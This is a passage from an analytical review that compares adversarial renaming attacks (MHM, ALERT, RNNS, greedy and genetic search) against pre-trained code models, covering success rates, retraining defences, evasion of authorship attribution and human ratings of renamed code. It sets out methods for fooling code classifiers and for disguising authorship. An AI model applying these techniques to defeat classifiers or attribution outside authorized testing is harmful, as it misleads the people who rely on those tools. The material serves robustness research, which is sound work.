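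Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three pre-trained models on each of six tasks and attacked the resulting 18 models. RNNS had a higher success rate than MHM on all 18, by 0.8 to 33 percentage points. Nine of the models classified programs by function, using the datasets Java250, Python800 and C1000, which, like OJ, consist of solutions to programming problems.

| Dataset | Attacked model | ALERT | MHM | RNNS |
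|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | CodeBERT | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| Java250 | GraphCodeBERT | 46.7% | 46.1% | 72.3% |
| Java250 | CodeT5 | 52.0% | 30.6% | 63.8% |
| Python800 | CodeBERT | 58.3% | 56.7% | 77.9% |
| Python800 | GraphCodeBERT | 51.9% | 54.2% | 71.4% |
| Python800 | CodeT5 | 52.8% | 37.0% | 69.1% |
| C1000 | CodeBERT | 53.5% | 59.8% | 73.0% |
| C1000 | GraphCodeBERT | 52.7% | 45.9% | 72.2% |
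| C1000 | CodeT5 | 47.9% | 36.5% | 59.0% |

On these nine models, RNNS averaged 70.4%, ALERT 51.8% and MHM 49.0%. RNNS also averaged fewer queries, 722 against 775 for ALERT and 870 for MHM, so its lead did not come from searching longer. MHM did worst on CodeT5, where it trailed ALERT on all three datasets. Across all 18 models, however, MHM beat ALERT on ten and averaged about three points higher, a much smaller lead than in the study by Du and colleagues.

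RNNS has both a new search and a new list of names, and two further experiments help to separate their effects. In one, Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed the limits on similarity and length so that the same search could use more names. Average success on the nine functionality classifiers rose from 70.4% to 76.2%, with the largest improvement, almost 12 percentage points, for CodeT5 on Java250. The limits had therefore lowered RNNS's success rate in the comparison with MHM, which had no such limits.

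Zhang, Ma and colleagues also took two searches designed for text and ran them on RNNS's own list of candidate names. Particle swarm optimization, which moves a population of candidates towards the best ones found so far, fooled CodeBERT on 47.3% of Java250 programs and needed 5,076 queries on average. A second method, which sorts candidates into groups and samples from them, needed only 397 queries but succeeded 31.6% of the time. RNNS reached 75.1% with 816 queries. The choice of search clearly mattered with so large a list, but they didn't run MHM on it, so we can't tell how much of RNNS's lead over MHM came from the search.

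MHM won one comparison in the paper. Yang and colleagues retrained a clone-detection model on ALERT's examples, and MHM fooled this hardened model 28.2% of the time, against 12.9% for RNNS. RNNS did slightly better on a hardened vulnerability detector, with 95.4% against MHM's 92.2%.

### The same names for every search

Wen and colleagues varied the candidate names and the search method separately. They attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on functionality classification (Java250), vulnerability detection, clone detection and authorship attribution. One list of candidates contains up to 30 names per variable, suggested by CodeBERT and chosen for their similarity to the original name. Another contains random strings, such as `IXSfZ`. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

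| Search | Suggested names, all tasks | Suggested names, Java250 | Random strings, all tasks | Random strings, Java250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 49.3% | 56.0% | 53.2% | 72.5% |
| Beam | 46.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| PWVS | 46.1% | 53.1% | 46.2% | 60.3% |
| CodeAttack | 46.0% | 54.5% | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| RNNS | 45.8% | 52.2% | 45.6% | 58.8% |
| Greedy | 45.1% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 59.0% |
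| MHM | 38.0% | 38.9% | 45.6% | 59.9% |
| Random search | not run | not run | 26.2% | 32.2% |

With suggested names, MHM was clearly the weakest search. Five of the other six were within about a point of one another, and genetic search was about three points ahead of them. With random strings, MHM matched greedy search, both overall and on Java250. CodeAttack fell far behind, presumably because it rejects changes that make the code too different from the original, as random strings usually do.

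RNNS beat ALERT on every model in its developers' study, but here, with a shared list of names, it did no better than greedy search. Much of its earlier lead probably came from its large collection of real names. The version that Wen and colleagues describe also sounds simpler, since it uses a large set of names to rank the variables and then searches greedily.

Random search used only random strings, so the fair comparison for its 26.2% is MHM's 45.6% on random strings. MHM's 38.0% is for suggested names, so comparing random search with that figure would not isolate the effect of the search method.

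The query counts in this study can't be right as per-program averages. Wen and colleagues limited MHM to 100 iterations, which would allow about 3,000 queries at 30 names per iteration, yet they report an average of 177,469. Dividing by 100 gives about 1,775, close to what Du and colleagues measured, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place. The ratios between searches are still usable if the same error affects them all. With suggested names, MHM used about seven times as many queries as greedy search. With random strings, it used 12 times as many and had the same success rate.

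MHM also used about 90 times as many queries as random search. If dividing by 100 is the right correction, random search made only about eight queries per program, perhaps one new name for each variable. MHM's 19-point lead therefore doesn't show that the acceptance rule helps, because random search might have done much better with as many queries.

### Functionality classification on Java250

On Java250, the results with suggested names varied a good deal between models:

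| Attacked model | Greedy | Genetic | MHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 49.5% | 56.3% | 34.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 37.8% | 48.7% | 25.6% |
| CodeT5 | 69.2% | 63.0% | 56.3% |

Overall, MHM was 12 to 15 points behind greedy search on all three models. Nearly all of this deficit came from Java250, which has 250 labels, and authorship attribution, which has 66. In vulnerability detection, the two methods averaged 62.0% and 61.2%, although MHM was 16 points behind on CodeBERT and ahead on the other two models. In clone detection, they averaged 14.3% and 15.2%.

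The earlier example with two identifiers suggests a reason. MHM was slower than hill climbing there because it kept discarding helpful names before it could combine them. A vulnerability detector with only 64% accuracy often has low confidence in its answer, so one renaming may be enough to change it. A functionality classifier with over 90% accuracy is probably more confident, so an attack may need several helpful names at once. This is a guess, because Wen and colleagues don't report the models' confidence.

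MHM's trouble with suggested names more likely comes from how it chooses among names or keeps the good ones than from its random choice of identifiers. Wen and colleagues ran beam search with several ways of deciding which variable to rename first, and random order did at most about two percentage points worse on average.

Wen and colleagues also tested a longer list of up to 90 CodeBERT suggestions per variable, ranked by how little each changed the vector for the whole program. On Java250, this raised greedy search from 52.2% to 63.2%, but MHM fell from 38.9% to 36.7%. Greedy search can pick the best of the extra names, but MHM evidently didn't make use of them.

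### How the name list changes the verdict

The Java250 results support both of the conflicting conclusions, depending on which names each method uses. MHM outperforms greedy search by 59.9% to 52.2% when MHM uses random strings and greedy search uses suggested names. This resembles the comparison between MHM and ALERT in the study by Du and colleagues. When both use suggested names, MHM does worse, at 38.9% to 52.2%, and when both use random strings, they perform about equally.

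CodeBERT's suggestions tend to resemble the original names, so they preserve much of the information the model relied on. An attack may then need to find and combine the few suggestions that mislead the model. Any random string removes the information in the old name, so choosing carefully matters less and MHM's wandering does little harm. Choosing still matters somewhat, since genetic search did much better on random strings than either MHM or greedy search.

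"Random names" can mean real names drawn at random from a vocabulary, as in the original MHM, or random strings, and the two gave very different results in clone detection. Du and colleagues measured a success rate of 47.1% with the original MHM on CodeBERT, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured 39.7% on the same dataset and type of model. Wen and colleagues measured 22.7% with names suggested by CodeBERT. With random strings, MHM averaged only 3.7% across their three models, and greedy search did no better. In this task, the new name may have to suggest something else, as `maxindex` did when it replaced `sushu`, because removing the old name may not be enough.

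*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) states that existing work had shown MHM to underperform ALERT. That work was the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which MHM had to use ALERT's names. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that RNNS is more effective than MHM. This is correct for the two complete attacks, but it does not establish which part of RNNS made the difference. Comparisons between MHM and another attack need to specify the names that each one used.

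### Differences that names don't explain

The name list can't account for every discrepancy. On Java250, MHM fooled CodeT5 30.6% of the time with vocabulary names (Zhang, Ma and colleagues) and 56.3% of the time with suggested names (Wen and colleagues). If vocabulary names were always the stronger choice, they would have the higher rate here, as they do for CodeBERT (74.0%, compared with 34.9% for suggested names).

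The two CodeT5 classifiers differed, however. Zhang, Ma and colleagues' classifier was 97.7% accurate on ordinary programs, and Wen and colleagues' was 92.1% accurate. Random search with random strings fooled Wen and colleagues' classifier 61.1% of the time, compared with 20.5% for CodeBERT. Training can evidently change a model's robustness enough to hide the effect of the names.

ALERT's results also vary between studies. For clone detection on CodeBERT, Du and colleagues measured a success rate of 14.5%, while Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured 28.7%, although the attack, dataset and type of model were nominally the same. Wen and colleagues report incompatible figures within one paper. A chart shows ALERT at 60.5% and greedy search at 49.5% on Java250 with CodeBERT, but a table gives the two the same average over three models. The averages could match only if ALERT did worse than greedy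 search, its own first stage, on at least one of the other two models. Greedy and genetic search are therefore safer points of comparison than ALERT in that study.

The implementations of MHM may also differ. Du and colleagues adapted the original code for each attack. Wen and colleagues adapted code from the ALERT, CodeAttack and RNNS projects, so their version of MHM probably descends from the one by Yang and colleagues, which appears to have an indexing error. If Wen and colleagues inherited the error, it would hurt MHM most when good names are rare and a search has to keep the ones it finds, which is the pattern they found. They don't mention checking for the error.

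None of these studies isolates the effect of the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule. That would require running the same code with the same batches of names and the same number of queries, and changing only whether the search accepts proposals by MHM's ratio, accepts only improvements, or accepts everything. The study by Wen and colleagues comes closest because its searches use the same candidate names, but they differ in budget and in how they pick identifiers.

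Wen and colleagues also did not test the names that MHM was designed to use, which are real names drawn from the training programs. Their lists contain CodeBERT's suggestions or random strings instead. With a training vocabulary, greedy or genetic search might do even better than MHM. MHM might also gain ground, because a list of thousands of names is too long for greedy search to test in full. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that RNNS handled a large list well, but they did not compare it with greedy search on that list.

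### Does MHM find examples that other searches miss?

Wen and colleagues write that MHM finds more unique adversarial examples than the other searches, meaning successes on programs where the others fail. If so, MHM could be worth running alongside another search despite its lower success rate. Their evidence is a grid with one row and one column for each search. For Java250, the cell in MHM's row and greedy search's column contains 0.23, and the cell with the row and column swapped contains 0.02.

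The large numbers in MHM's row must count the programs on which greedy search succeeded and MHM failed, although they have been read as MHM's unique successes. MHM's success rate was 13 points lower than greedy search's. It would have been higher if MHM had fooled the models on many programs that greedy search missed, and greedy search on hardly any that MHM missed.

Results for combined attacks confirm this. On Java250 with suggested names, beam search alone succeeded 53.8% of the time. Adding MHM raised this only to 54.8%, while adding genetic search instead raised it to 61.2%. In vulnerability detection, however, adding MHM to beam search raised success from 62.2% to 81.6%, so MHM found many examples that beam search had missed. Genetic search found most of these too, and adding MHM to it raised success by less than four percentage points.

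Wen and colleagues also tested whether examples that fool one model fool another. About 33% of MHM's successes did, the highest share of any search. But MHM succeeded less often, and probably on the programs that were easiest to misclassify. Its transferable examples came to 13% of all correctly classified programs, slightly below the 14% or 15% for the other searches that used the same names. For code comment generation, *Security of Language Models for Code* reports that ACCENT's examples transferred better than those from a Metropolis-Hastings attack.

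### Retraining on examples from different searches

MHM was designed partly to produce examples for adversarial training, so a search method's value also depends on how much its examples help with that training. Wen and colleagues used half of each test set to produce examples and retrain the models, and the other half for evaluation. They first checked how many adversarial examples made for the original model still fooled the retrained one. On Java250 with suggested names, retraining on MHM's examples reduced the success rate by 29.3 percentage points, compared with 46.6 for genetic search and 45.5 for greedy search.

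By this measure, MHM's examples harden models less. However, Wen and colleagues tested each retrained model with examples from the same search that had supplied its training examples, and MHM's success rate started lower, so it had less room to fall. Averaged over all tasks, the success rate fell from 37.8% to 23.4% for MHM and from 50.6% to 22.9% for genetic search, so the two ended almost level.

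They also ran new attacks on the retrained models. On Java250, MHM's success rate fell from 38.9% to 28.0% and genetic search's fell from 56.0% to 40.0%, a relative drop of a little under 30% for each. These figures don't show how well a model trained on MHM's examples would resist genetic search, or the reverse, which someone choosing between the two methods would need to know.

The amount of training data differed too, because Wen and colleagues added only successful examples and MHM produced fewer of them. MHM's examples could bring a smaller total improvement even if each one were just as useful. Giving every model the same number of examples would separate the effect of quantity from that of usefulness.

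Zhang, Ma and colleagues retrained CodeBERT for Java250 on RNNS's examples and tested it with several attacks. They used a contrastive method, which generally teaches a model to represent a program and its altered version in similar ways. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on ordinary programs. The success rate of RNNS fell from 75.1% to 19.7% and that of MHM from 74.0% to 6.7%, but ALERT's fell only from 50.5% to 42.9%. Training on RNNS's real names protected the model almost completely against MHM's vocabulary names but did little against ALERT's names, which a language model suggests. A developer who tested the retrained model with MHM alone would have wrongly concluded that renaming attacks were no longer a serious problem.

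## Experiments on authorship attribution

Zhang and colleagues designed MHM for functionality classification, and Yang and colleagues appear to have been the first to run it on authorship attribution. In their list of the tasks on which each published attack was originally tested, Du and colleagues give only functionality classification for MHM but include authorship attribution for ALERT. Two other groups later ran MHM on the same Google Code Jam data as Yang and colleagues. The test set in all three studies had only 132 files, so a difference of a few percentage points may reflect only a handful of programs.

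### The ALERT experiment

Yang and colleagues started with ten Python files by each of 70 contestants. Some turned out to contain C++, and removing them left 660 files by 66 authors. They used 528 files for training and 132 for testing, or about eight and two per author. CodeBERT reached 90.35% accuracy and GraphCodeBERT 89.48%, compared with 1.5% for random guessing.

They then attacked both models with ALERT and with MHM-NS. The table shows how many of 109 correctly classified programs were misclassified after each attack. The middle column gives the result of ALERT's greedy first stage alone.

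| Attacked model | MHM-NS | ALERT, greedy stage only | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 21 (19.27%) | 33 (30.28%) | 39 (35.78%) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 35 (32.11%) | 51 (46.79%) | 67 (61.47%) |

In this experiment, MHM used the names suggested for ALERT, so the results compare two ways of searching the same list. They don't show how well MHM would have done with the names it was designed to use.

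ALERT also did better than MHM-NS on the other two tasks. In vulnerability detection, it scored 53.62% and 76.95%, against 35.66% and 55.17% for MHM-NS. In clone detection, it scored 27.79% and 7.96%, against 20.05% and 3.42%. Across all three tasks, ALERT needed 49.62% fewer queries than MHM-NS, and its greedy stage alone needed 82.57% fewer, so a larger query budget can't explain its lead.

### How much 109 programs can show

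If the test set had contained other files by the same authors, MHM-NS would probably have flipped a slightly different share of them. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. For a success rate *p* among *n* programs, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 21/109 and *n* = 109, it runs from 13.0% to 27.7%. The same formula gives 27.4% to 45.1% for ALERT on CodeBERT. These two ranges overlap slightly, but that doesn't make the gap between the attacks doubtful, because both rates are unlikely to be off by the maximum in opposite directions. It is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself:

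| ALERT's lead over MHM-NS | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, greedy stage only | 11.0 | −0.4 to 22.4 |
| CodeBERT, full attack | 16.5 | 4.9 to 28.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT, greedy stage only | 14.7 | 1.9 to 27.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT, full attack | 29.4 | 16.7 to 42.0 |

The full attack's lead holds up on both models, although it could be as small as five points on CodeBERT. The greedy stage's lead holds up on GraphCodeBERT but not quite on CodeBERT.

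Both attacks ran on the same programs, but these intervals treat them as if they had run on separate sets. A program-by-program comparison could be more decisive. The published totals would be strong evidence for the greedy stage if it flipped all 21 of the programs that MHM-NS flipped and 12 more, but weak evidence if the two attacks mostly succeeded on different programs. The totals don't show which happened.

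The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs, which seems to be large. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on the same data and got 82.58% accuracy, almost eight points below the 90.35% that Yang and colleagues reported. The accuracy of the models in the ALERT study is also in some doubt. On 132 files, 90.35% means about 119 correct answers, but the success rates are fractions of 109. The missing ten may have been programs with no local variable to rename, which Yang and colleagues left out. However, 109 out of 132 is 82.58%, the same accuracy that Wen and colleagues got, so the CodeBERT model that Yang and colleagues attacked may have been less accurate than they reported.

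This dataset is too small to narrow the interval around 19.27% to three points either way. That would take about 660 correctly classified test programs, which is as many files as the whole dataset contains.

### The same task with other names

The next table adds the results of Wen and colleagues, who gave every search the same suggested names, and of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who let MHM draw names from a vocabulary.

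| Attack | Names | Study | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Suggested | Yang | 19.3% | 32.1% | not run |
| MHM | Suggested | Wen | 23.9% | 28.3% | 58.3% |
| MHM | Vocabulary | Zhang, Ma | 64.7% | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| Greedy | Suggested | Wen | 33.9% | 48.5% | 73.8% |
| Genetic | Suggested | Wen | 38.5% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
| ALERT | Suggested | Yang | 35.8% | 61.5% | not run |
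| ALERT | Suggested | Zhang, Ma | 35.0% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| RNNS | Real names | Zhang, Ma | 73.4% | 80.4% | 71.8% |

The results with suggested names are similar across studies. MHM's rates in the first two rows differ by less than five points, well within sampling error, and so do ALERT's two sets of rates. Wen and colleagues also found MHM behind greedy search on all three models, by 10 to 20 points. The gap on CodeBERT, 11 programs, could be due to chance. The gaps on the other two models probably aren't, although the three comparisons share their test files and so are not fully independent.

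When MHM used vocabulary names, its success rate on CodeBERT was more than three times as high as in the ALERT study, and it went from 16 points behind ALERT to 30 points ahead. On GraphCodeBERT it was 17 points ahead. Both leads are too large to be explained by the choice of test files. On CodeT5 the two attacks had about the same success rate. ALERT's advantage on this task therefore depended on making MHM use ALERT's names.

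RNNS did better than MHM on all three models, but only by five to nine points, and with so few programs none of these leads is clear on its own. RNNS also used more queries on every model, for example 1,030 against 775 on CodeBERT. MHM's 64.70% on CodeBERT would be 70.5 of the 109 programs that the model classified correctly, so that figure must come from a different set of programs or contain an error, which is another reason not to rely on small differences here.

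In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, MHM also did better with random strings than with suggested names. Its success rate, averaged over the three models, rose from 36.8% to 50.4%. That nearly matched greedy search, which stayed at about 51% with either list, but MHM used about 7.5 times as many queries. Random search, which had only random strings and a small fraction of MHM's queries, reached 36.2%. Genetic search did much better than the other three, at 63.6%.

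In clone detection, random strings had made MHM almost useless. The contrast makes sense if authorship classifiers rely on an author's habitual names, because removing those names may be enough to mislead them, even if the new names don't point to another author.

Renaming identifiers to names that other contestants use may be even more effective. Zhang, Ma and colleagues took the names for RNNS from the dataset under attack, so a new name could be one the model associated with another contestant. When they removed RNNS's limits on similarity and length, the average success rate on authorship attribution rose from 75% to 91%, a much larger gain than on functionality classification, and the attack needed fewer queries.

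Some of that gain may have come from longer names alone. In the same study, MHM's successful attacks on the CodeBERT authorship model replaced an average of 7.5 variables and lengthened their names from about four characters to about eight. Many Code Jam files already exceed CodeBERT's limit of 512 tokens, so longer names can push more of the author's code out of the model's input.

### Attacks on retrained models

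Yang and colleagues retrained both models on examples produced by ALERT and then tested them on the adversarial programs that had fooled the original models. For authorship, the retrained CodeBERT classified 63.89% of the MHM-NS examples correctly, and the retrained GraphCodeBERT classified 98.72% correctly. Neither percentage is possible with the 21 and 35 successes in the main experiment, so it isn't clear how many examples they tested.

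Old adversarial examples are also an easy test for a retrained model, since an attacker can search for new ones. Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran a new MHM search against the CodeBERT model retrained on ALERT's examples. It succeeded 43.26% of the time, about a third less often than the 64.70% on their ordinary model.

A model retrained on RNNS's examples resisted the attacks better. MHM fooled it 23.58% of the time, RNNS 19.81% and ALERT 14.28%. MHM's lead over RNNS amounts to only about four programs. On Java250, the same retraining had cut MHM's success rate to 6.7%, so an authorship model's reliance on names seems harder to remove than a functionality model's.

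### What renaming leaves unchanged

Programmers leave other traces in their code besides the names they choose. Quiring, Maier and Rieck, in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, divide the evidence of authorship into three types. Layout features cover indentation, comments and bracket placement. Lexical features are the words and symbols, including names, keywords and calls to library functions. Syntactic features describe the code's structure, such as a preference for `while` loops over `for` loops.

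The version of MHM that Yang and colleagues used renames only local variables, so it leaves other lexical evidence of authorship unchanged, including function names, imported libraries and comments. A careful human reader could still recognize a contestant who begins every solution with the same imports and the same helper function for reading input.

Layout is less of an obstacle for an attacker because automatic formatting removes most differences in it. In a test by Quiring and colleagues, a classifier that used only layout identified 27.5% of 204 programmers, and 4.5% after a formatting tool had processed the code. Structure and library use take more work to disguise. The attack that Quiring and colleagues published in 2019 used a tree search to choose changes to control flow, data types and library calls as well as names. It reduced the accuracy of two authorship classifiers from over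 88% to 1%.

Renaming alone has often fooled pre-trained models, though. RNNS without its limits made the models misclassify about nine in ten of the programs they had classified correctly, even though renaming left all the structural evidence in the programs. Either the models gave that evidence too little weight, or longer names had pushed much of it out of their input.

Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, inserted comments, empty print statements and code that never runs into the Code Jam programs, without changing any names. Insertions at three carefully chosen places misled CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, another pre-trained model, on 23% to 30% of programs, compared with 15% to 20% for random choices.

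These rates are close to the 19.27% that MHM-NS achieved on CodeBERT. The models that Li and Tang attacked were only 74% to 78% accurate, so they may have been easier to fool. Still, some of MHM-NS's attacks may have succeeded only because an authorship model trained on eight files per author is unstable, and almost any edit can change its prediction in a borderline case. An experiment on MHM could check this by making the same number of harmless edits elsewhere in each program.

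Renaming is much less effective when the attacker wants to frame a particular person. In the experiments above, any wrong author counts as a success, which is enough for a programmer who wants to stay anonymous. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues had RNNS aim for a chosen author among the 66, it succeeded only 6.4% of the time on CodeBERT. MHM cannot aim for a chosen author, because its target distribution depends only on the probability of the correct label.

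### Newer and larger models

In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) tested seven pre-trained models on six datasets, including the 660 Code Jam files. On those files, CodeBERT was 92% accurate, GraphCodeBERT 94%, and DeepSeek-Coder, which is about ten times their size, 98%. They divided long files into pieces and added up the scores, so the smaller models could use the whole file instead of only the first 512 tokens. They also trained on nine tenths of the files at a time, slightly more than in the earlier studies.

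Their main attack used the language model GPT-4o rather than MHM. They asked it to rewrite programs in 28 ways, one at a time, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops, changing the naming style, adding print statements or removing comments. They had collected 4,753 solutions by 198 people to programming exercises on LeetCode, a site that checks answers automatically. GPT-4o rewrote the 4,072 solutions that at least one of the pre-trained models had attributed correctly, which produced 114,016 programs. LeetCode accepted 41.85% of these as correct, and 35,498 remained after further checks.

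The table shows how often these rewrites changed a correct attribution. Each model classifies a different set of programs correctly, so the last column compares the models only on programs that all of them got right. PbNN is an older neural network without pre-training, and the two ContraBERT models are versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with extra training on altered programs.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on LeetCode | Success of rewrites | Same programs |
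|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbNN | not given | 32% | 42.2% | not given |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.6% | not given |

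The larger models were easier to mislead, even though they were more accurate than CodeBERT on unaltered programs. Dipongkor and colleagues suggest that this depends more on which features a model uses than on its size. They estimated how much each type of token contributed to the predictions. The four smallest models drew on many types, while the larger ones depended heavily on a few, such as identifiers in UniXcoder and keywords in Code Llama. A rewrite that alters one of those few types therefore harms their predictions more.

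This is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for a trend with model size is weak. Code Llama looks worst by far, but they had the resources to train only 0.24% of its parameters for this task. Without Code Llama, the trend depends on UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder, and on the shared programs DeepSeek-Coder's rate is less than six points above CodeBERT's. The two largest models are also several generations old.

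MHM could still succeed against the smaller models despite their low rates here. GPT-4o made each rewrite without any feedback from the classifier, and the success rate appears to count every rewrite separately. Each program had nearly nine valid rewrites on average. An attacker who tried them all and kept the best would succeed on a larger share of programs than the reported rates, and MHM gets hundreds of attempts at each program.

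A second experiment in the same study supports this. Dipongkor and colleagues ran ALERT on five of the models and compared it with GPT-4o's renamings. ALERT succeeded 67% to 80% of the time, and GPT-4o 18% to 25%. They attribute the difference to ALERT's use of the pre-trained model underneath each classifier to generate candidate names. ALERT also tests its names on the classifier and keeps those that work, which alone could account for much of the gap. It succeeded on at least two thirds of the programs even against the ContraBERT models, whose extra training had included renamed programs.

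Dipongkor and colleagues couldn't run ALERT on DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama, because neither model was trained to fill in masked tokens, and ALERT relies on that ability to generate replacement names. MHM with a vocabulary has no such requirement and could attack both models as long as they returned probabilities, but the study did not include it.

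## Human ratings of the new names

MHM's target distribution doesn't reward names that suit the program, and its proposals ignore what the old name meant. Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with a short C function that checks whether a buffer is empty:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

MHM fooled the classifier by renaming the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in both places where it occurs, and ALERT did so by renaming it to `queue`. MHM's name doesn't suit a buffer, but it isn't gibberish. The function comes from a dataset built from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and Qemu, and `qmp` is Qemu's abbreviation for its control protocol. A Qemu programmer probably wrote the name for something else, and MHM reused it here.

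### Four programmers and 100 snippets

Yang and colleagues asked four programmers who were not authors of the paper to rate such renamings. Each had a computer science degree and at least four years of programming experience. The snippets came from the vulnerability dataset and had at most 200 tokens, so that they were quick to read. ALERT, MHM and MHM-NS had all fooled the classifier on each snippet, and all three had renamed at least one of the same variables. Yang and colleagues drew 100 of the 196 snippets that met these conditions.

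The raters saw each altered snippet beside the original, with the changed variables highlighted, and didn't know which attack had made the changes. They scored their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). ALERT averaged 3.95 and MHM-NS slightly less. The paper gives two averages for MHM, 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results. Both mean the raters generally disagreed with the statement.

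All four people rated MHM below ALERT. If programmers were evenly split between the two, four chosen at random would all rate ALERT higher one time in 16, so the agreement alone would be weak evidence. The gap of about two points on a five-point scale makes the result much more convincing. The small gap between ALERT and MHM-NS is less reliable, and another four people might reverse it.

The statement also combines two questions. `qmp_async_cmd_handler` looks like a name a programmer would write, but it doesn't preserve the meaning of `buffer`, and a rater who gave it a 1 may have objected only to the change in meaning. A code reviewer who receives only the altered program couldn't make that objection, because they don't know the variable's original name. They would have to notice, without any highlighting, that the new name doesn't fit.

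### What the ratings judge

MHM and MHM-NS use the same search and differ only in their lists of candidate names. Changing the list raised the average rating by almost two points, while replacing the search with ALERT's raised it only a little further. MHM's low rating therefore comes mostly from its candidate names rather than from Metropolis-Hastings sampling.

The search can still affect how a program looks, because it determines how many variables change. ALERT renamed a smaller share of variables than MHM-NS on every model that Yang and colleagues attacked, which may explain ALERT's slightly higher rating. In an example from Zhang, Ma and colleagues, RNNS fooled a Java250 classifier by renaming one variable from `b` to `h`, while ALERT renamed two. MHM renamed almost all of them and tended to use longer names. Across their experiments, MHM changed the length of a name by 3.4 to 6.8 characters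 on average, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 for RNNS. However, ALERT replaced more variables than MHM overall. MHM had its own vocabulary in that study, so it may have needed fewer renamings than MHM-NS does to change a prediction.

### Random strings and suggested names

Wen and colleagues asked three developers, each with more than five years' experience, to judge renamed programs from the authorship task. The developers scored each program 0 if its names looked unnatural, 1 if it was hard to judge, and 2 if it looked natural. Wen and colleagues converted these scores into a "detection rate", which is higher for less natural code.

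| Source of names | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| CodeBERT suggestions similar to the old name | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| CodeBERT suggestions that keep the whole program similar | 35% | 21% | 28% |

"Hard to judge" counts as half a detection, so a rate of 10% could mean that a developer rejected a tenth of the programs or found a fifth of them hard to judge. The exact percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 programs per list. Each search contributed three programs, probably for each of the three models, so MHM would have produced only about nine of the 72.

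This study therefore compares lists of names and provides little evidence about MHM itself. It also leaves out the kind of list MHM was designed for, with names such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` that are odd only in some programs. The developers rejected random strings such as `IXSfZ` almost unanimously, but those strings are odd in any program, so the result shouldn't be read as a rating of the original MHM.

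The two lists of suggestions probably differ because a single name has little influence on the vector for a whole program, so a poor substitute can leave that vector almost unchanged. The list based on program vectors was also three times as long, so it included lower-ranked names. The list with the better-looking names was less effective on most tasks.

### A harsher judge

*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 rate more than 50,000 successful attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. GPT-4 saw the original and altered programs and scored each new name from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. The table compares GPT-4's average scores with those of two human panels. The second panel comes from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, which followed the design of the ALERT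 study but used four different raters, and programs from five tasks.

| Attack | ALERT study | Second panel | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 1.86 or 2.18 | not rated | 1.16 |
| WIR-Random | not rated | not rated | 1.18 |
| CARROT | not rated | 2.94 | not rated |
| ALERT | 3.95 | about 4.5 | 1.94 |
| BeamAttack | not rated | not rated | 2.33 |

ALERT's average differs by about half a point between two human panels with the same design, so scores from different panels aren't directly comparable. CARROT's lead over MHM, for instance, could be partly due to more generous raters or easier programs.

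GPT-4 also rated ALERT above MHM, but rated both as unnatural. For example, it flagged a change from `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`, which contains a meaningless word. Mu and colleagues compared its scores with those of six programmers. For ALERT's examples, the programmers' scores matched GPT-4's exactly 49% of the time and were within one point 90% of the time. Even if the programmers had scored ALERT higher than GPT-4 did in every disagreement, their average could hardly have exceeded 2.8, far below the 3.95 in the ALERT study. The two groups of human raters therefore seem to disagree about ALERT. This may be because the programs differed, since the ALERT study used only short C snippets, or because the question was worded differently.

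People and GPT-4 gave MHM's examples the same score 86% of the time. This is only weak evidence that they judge the examples similarly, because GPT-4 gave about 85% of them the lowest score, 1, and a rater who gave every example that score would have matched GPT-4 almost as often.

None of the human panels rated unaltered programs, so it isn't clear what score ordinary code would get. Mu and colleagues provide a partial answer with a smaller language model that they trained to imitate GPT-4's ratings. They ran it on 1,000 ordinary programs from each of three tasks, and it gave more than 60% of them a score of 4 or lower, but only 4% to 9% a score of 2 or lower. GPT-4 gave nearly all of MHM's examples a 1 or a 2, so they are clearly different from ordinary code, even though ordinary code often falls short of a perfect score.

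### Similarity and edit distance

Automatic measures are cheaper than human raters and can cover every example. Du and colleagues used four:

- The identifier change rate is the number of renamed identifiers divided by the number of identifiers, totalled over all the examples.
- The token change rate is the share of all tokens in the code that changed.
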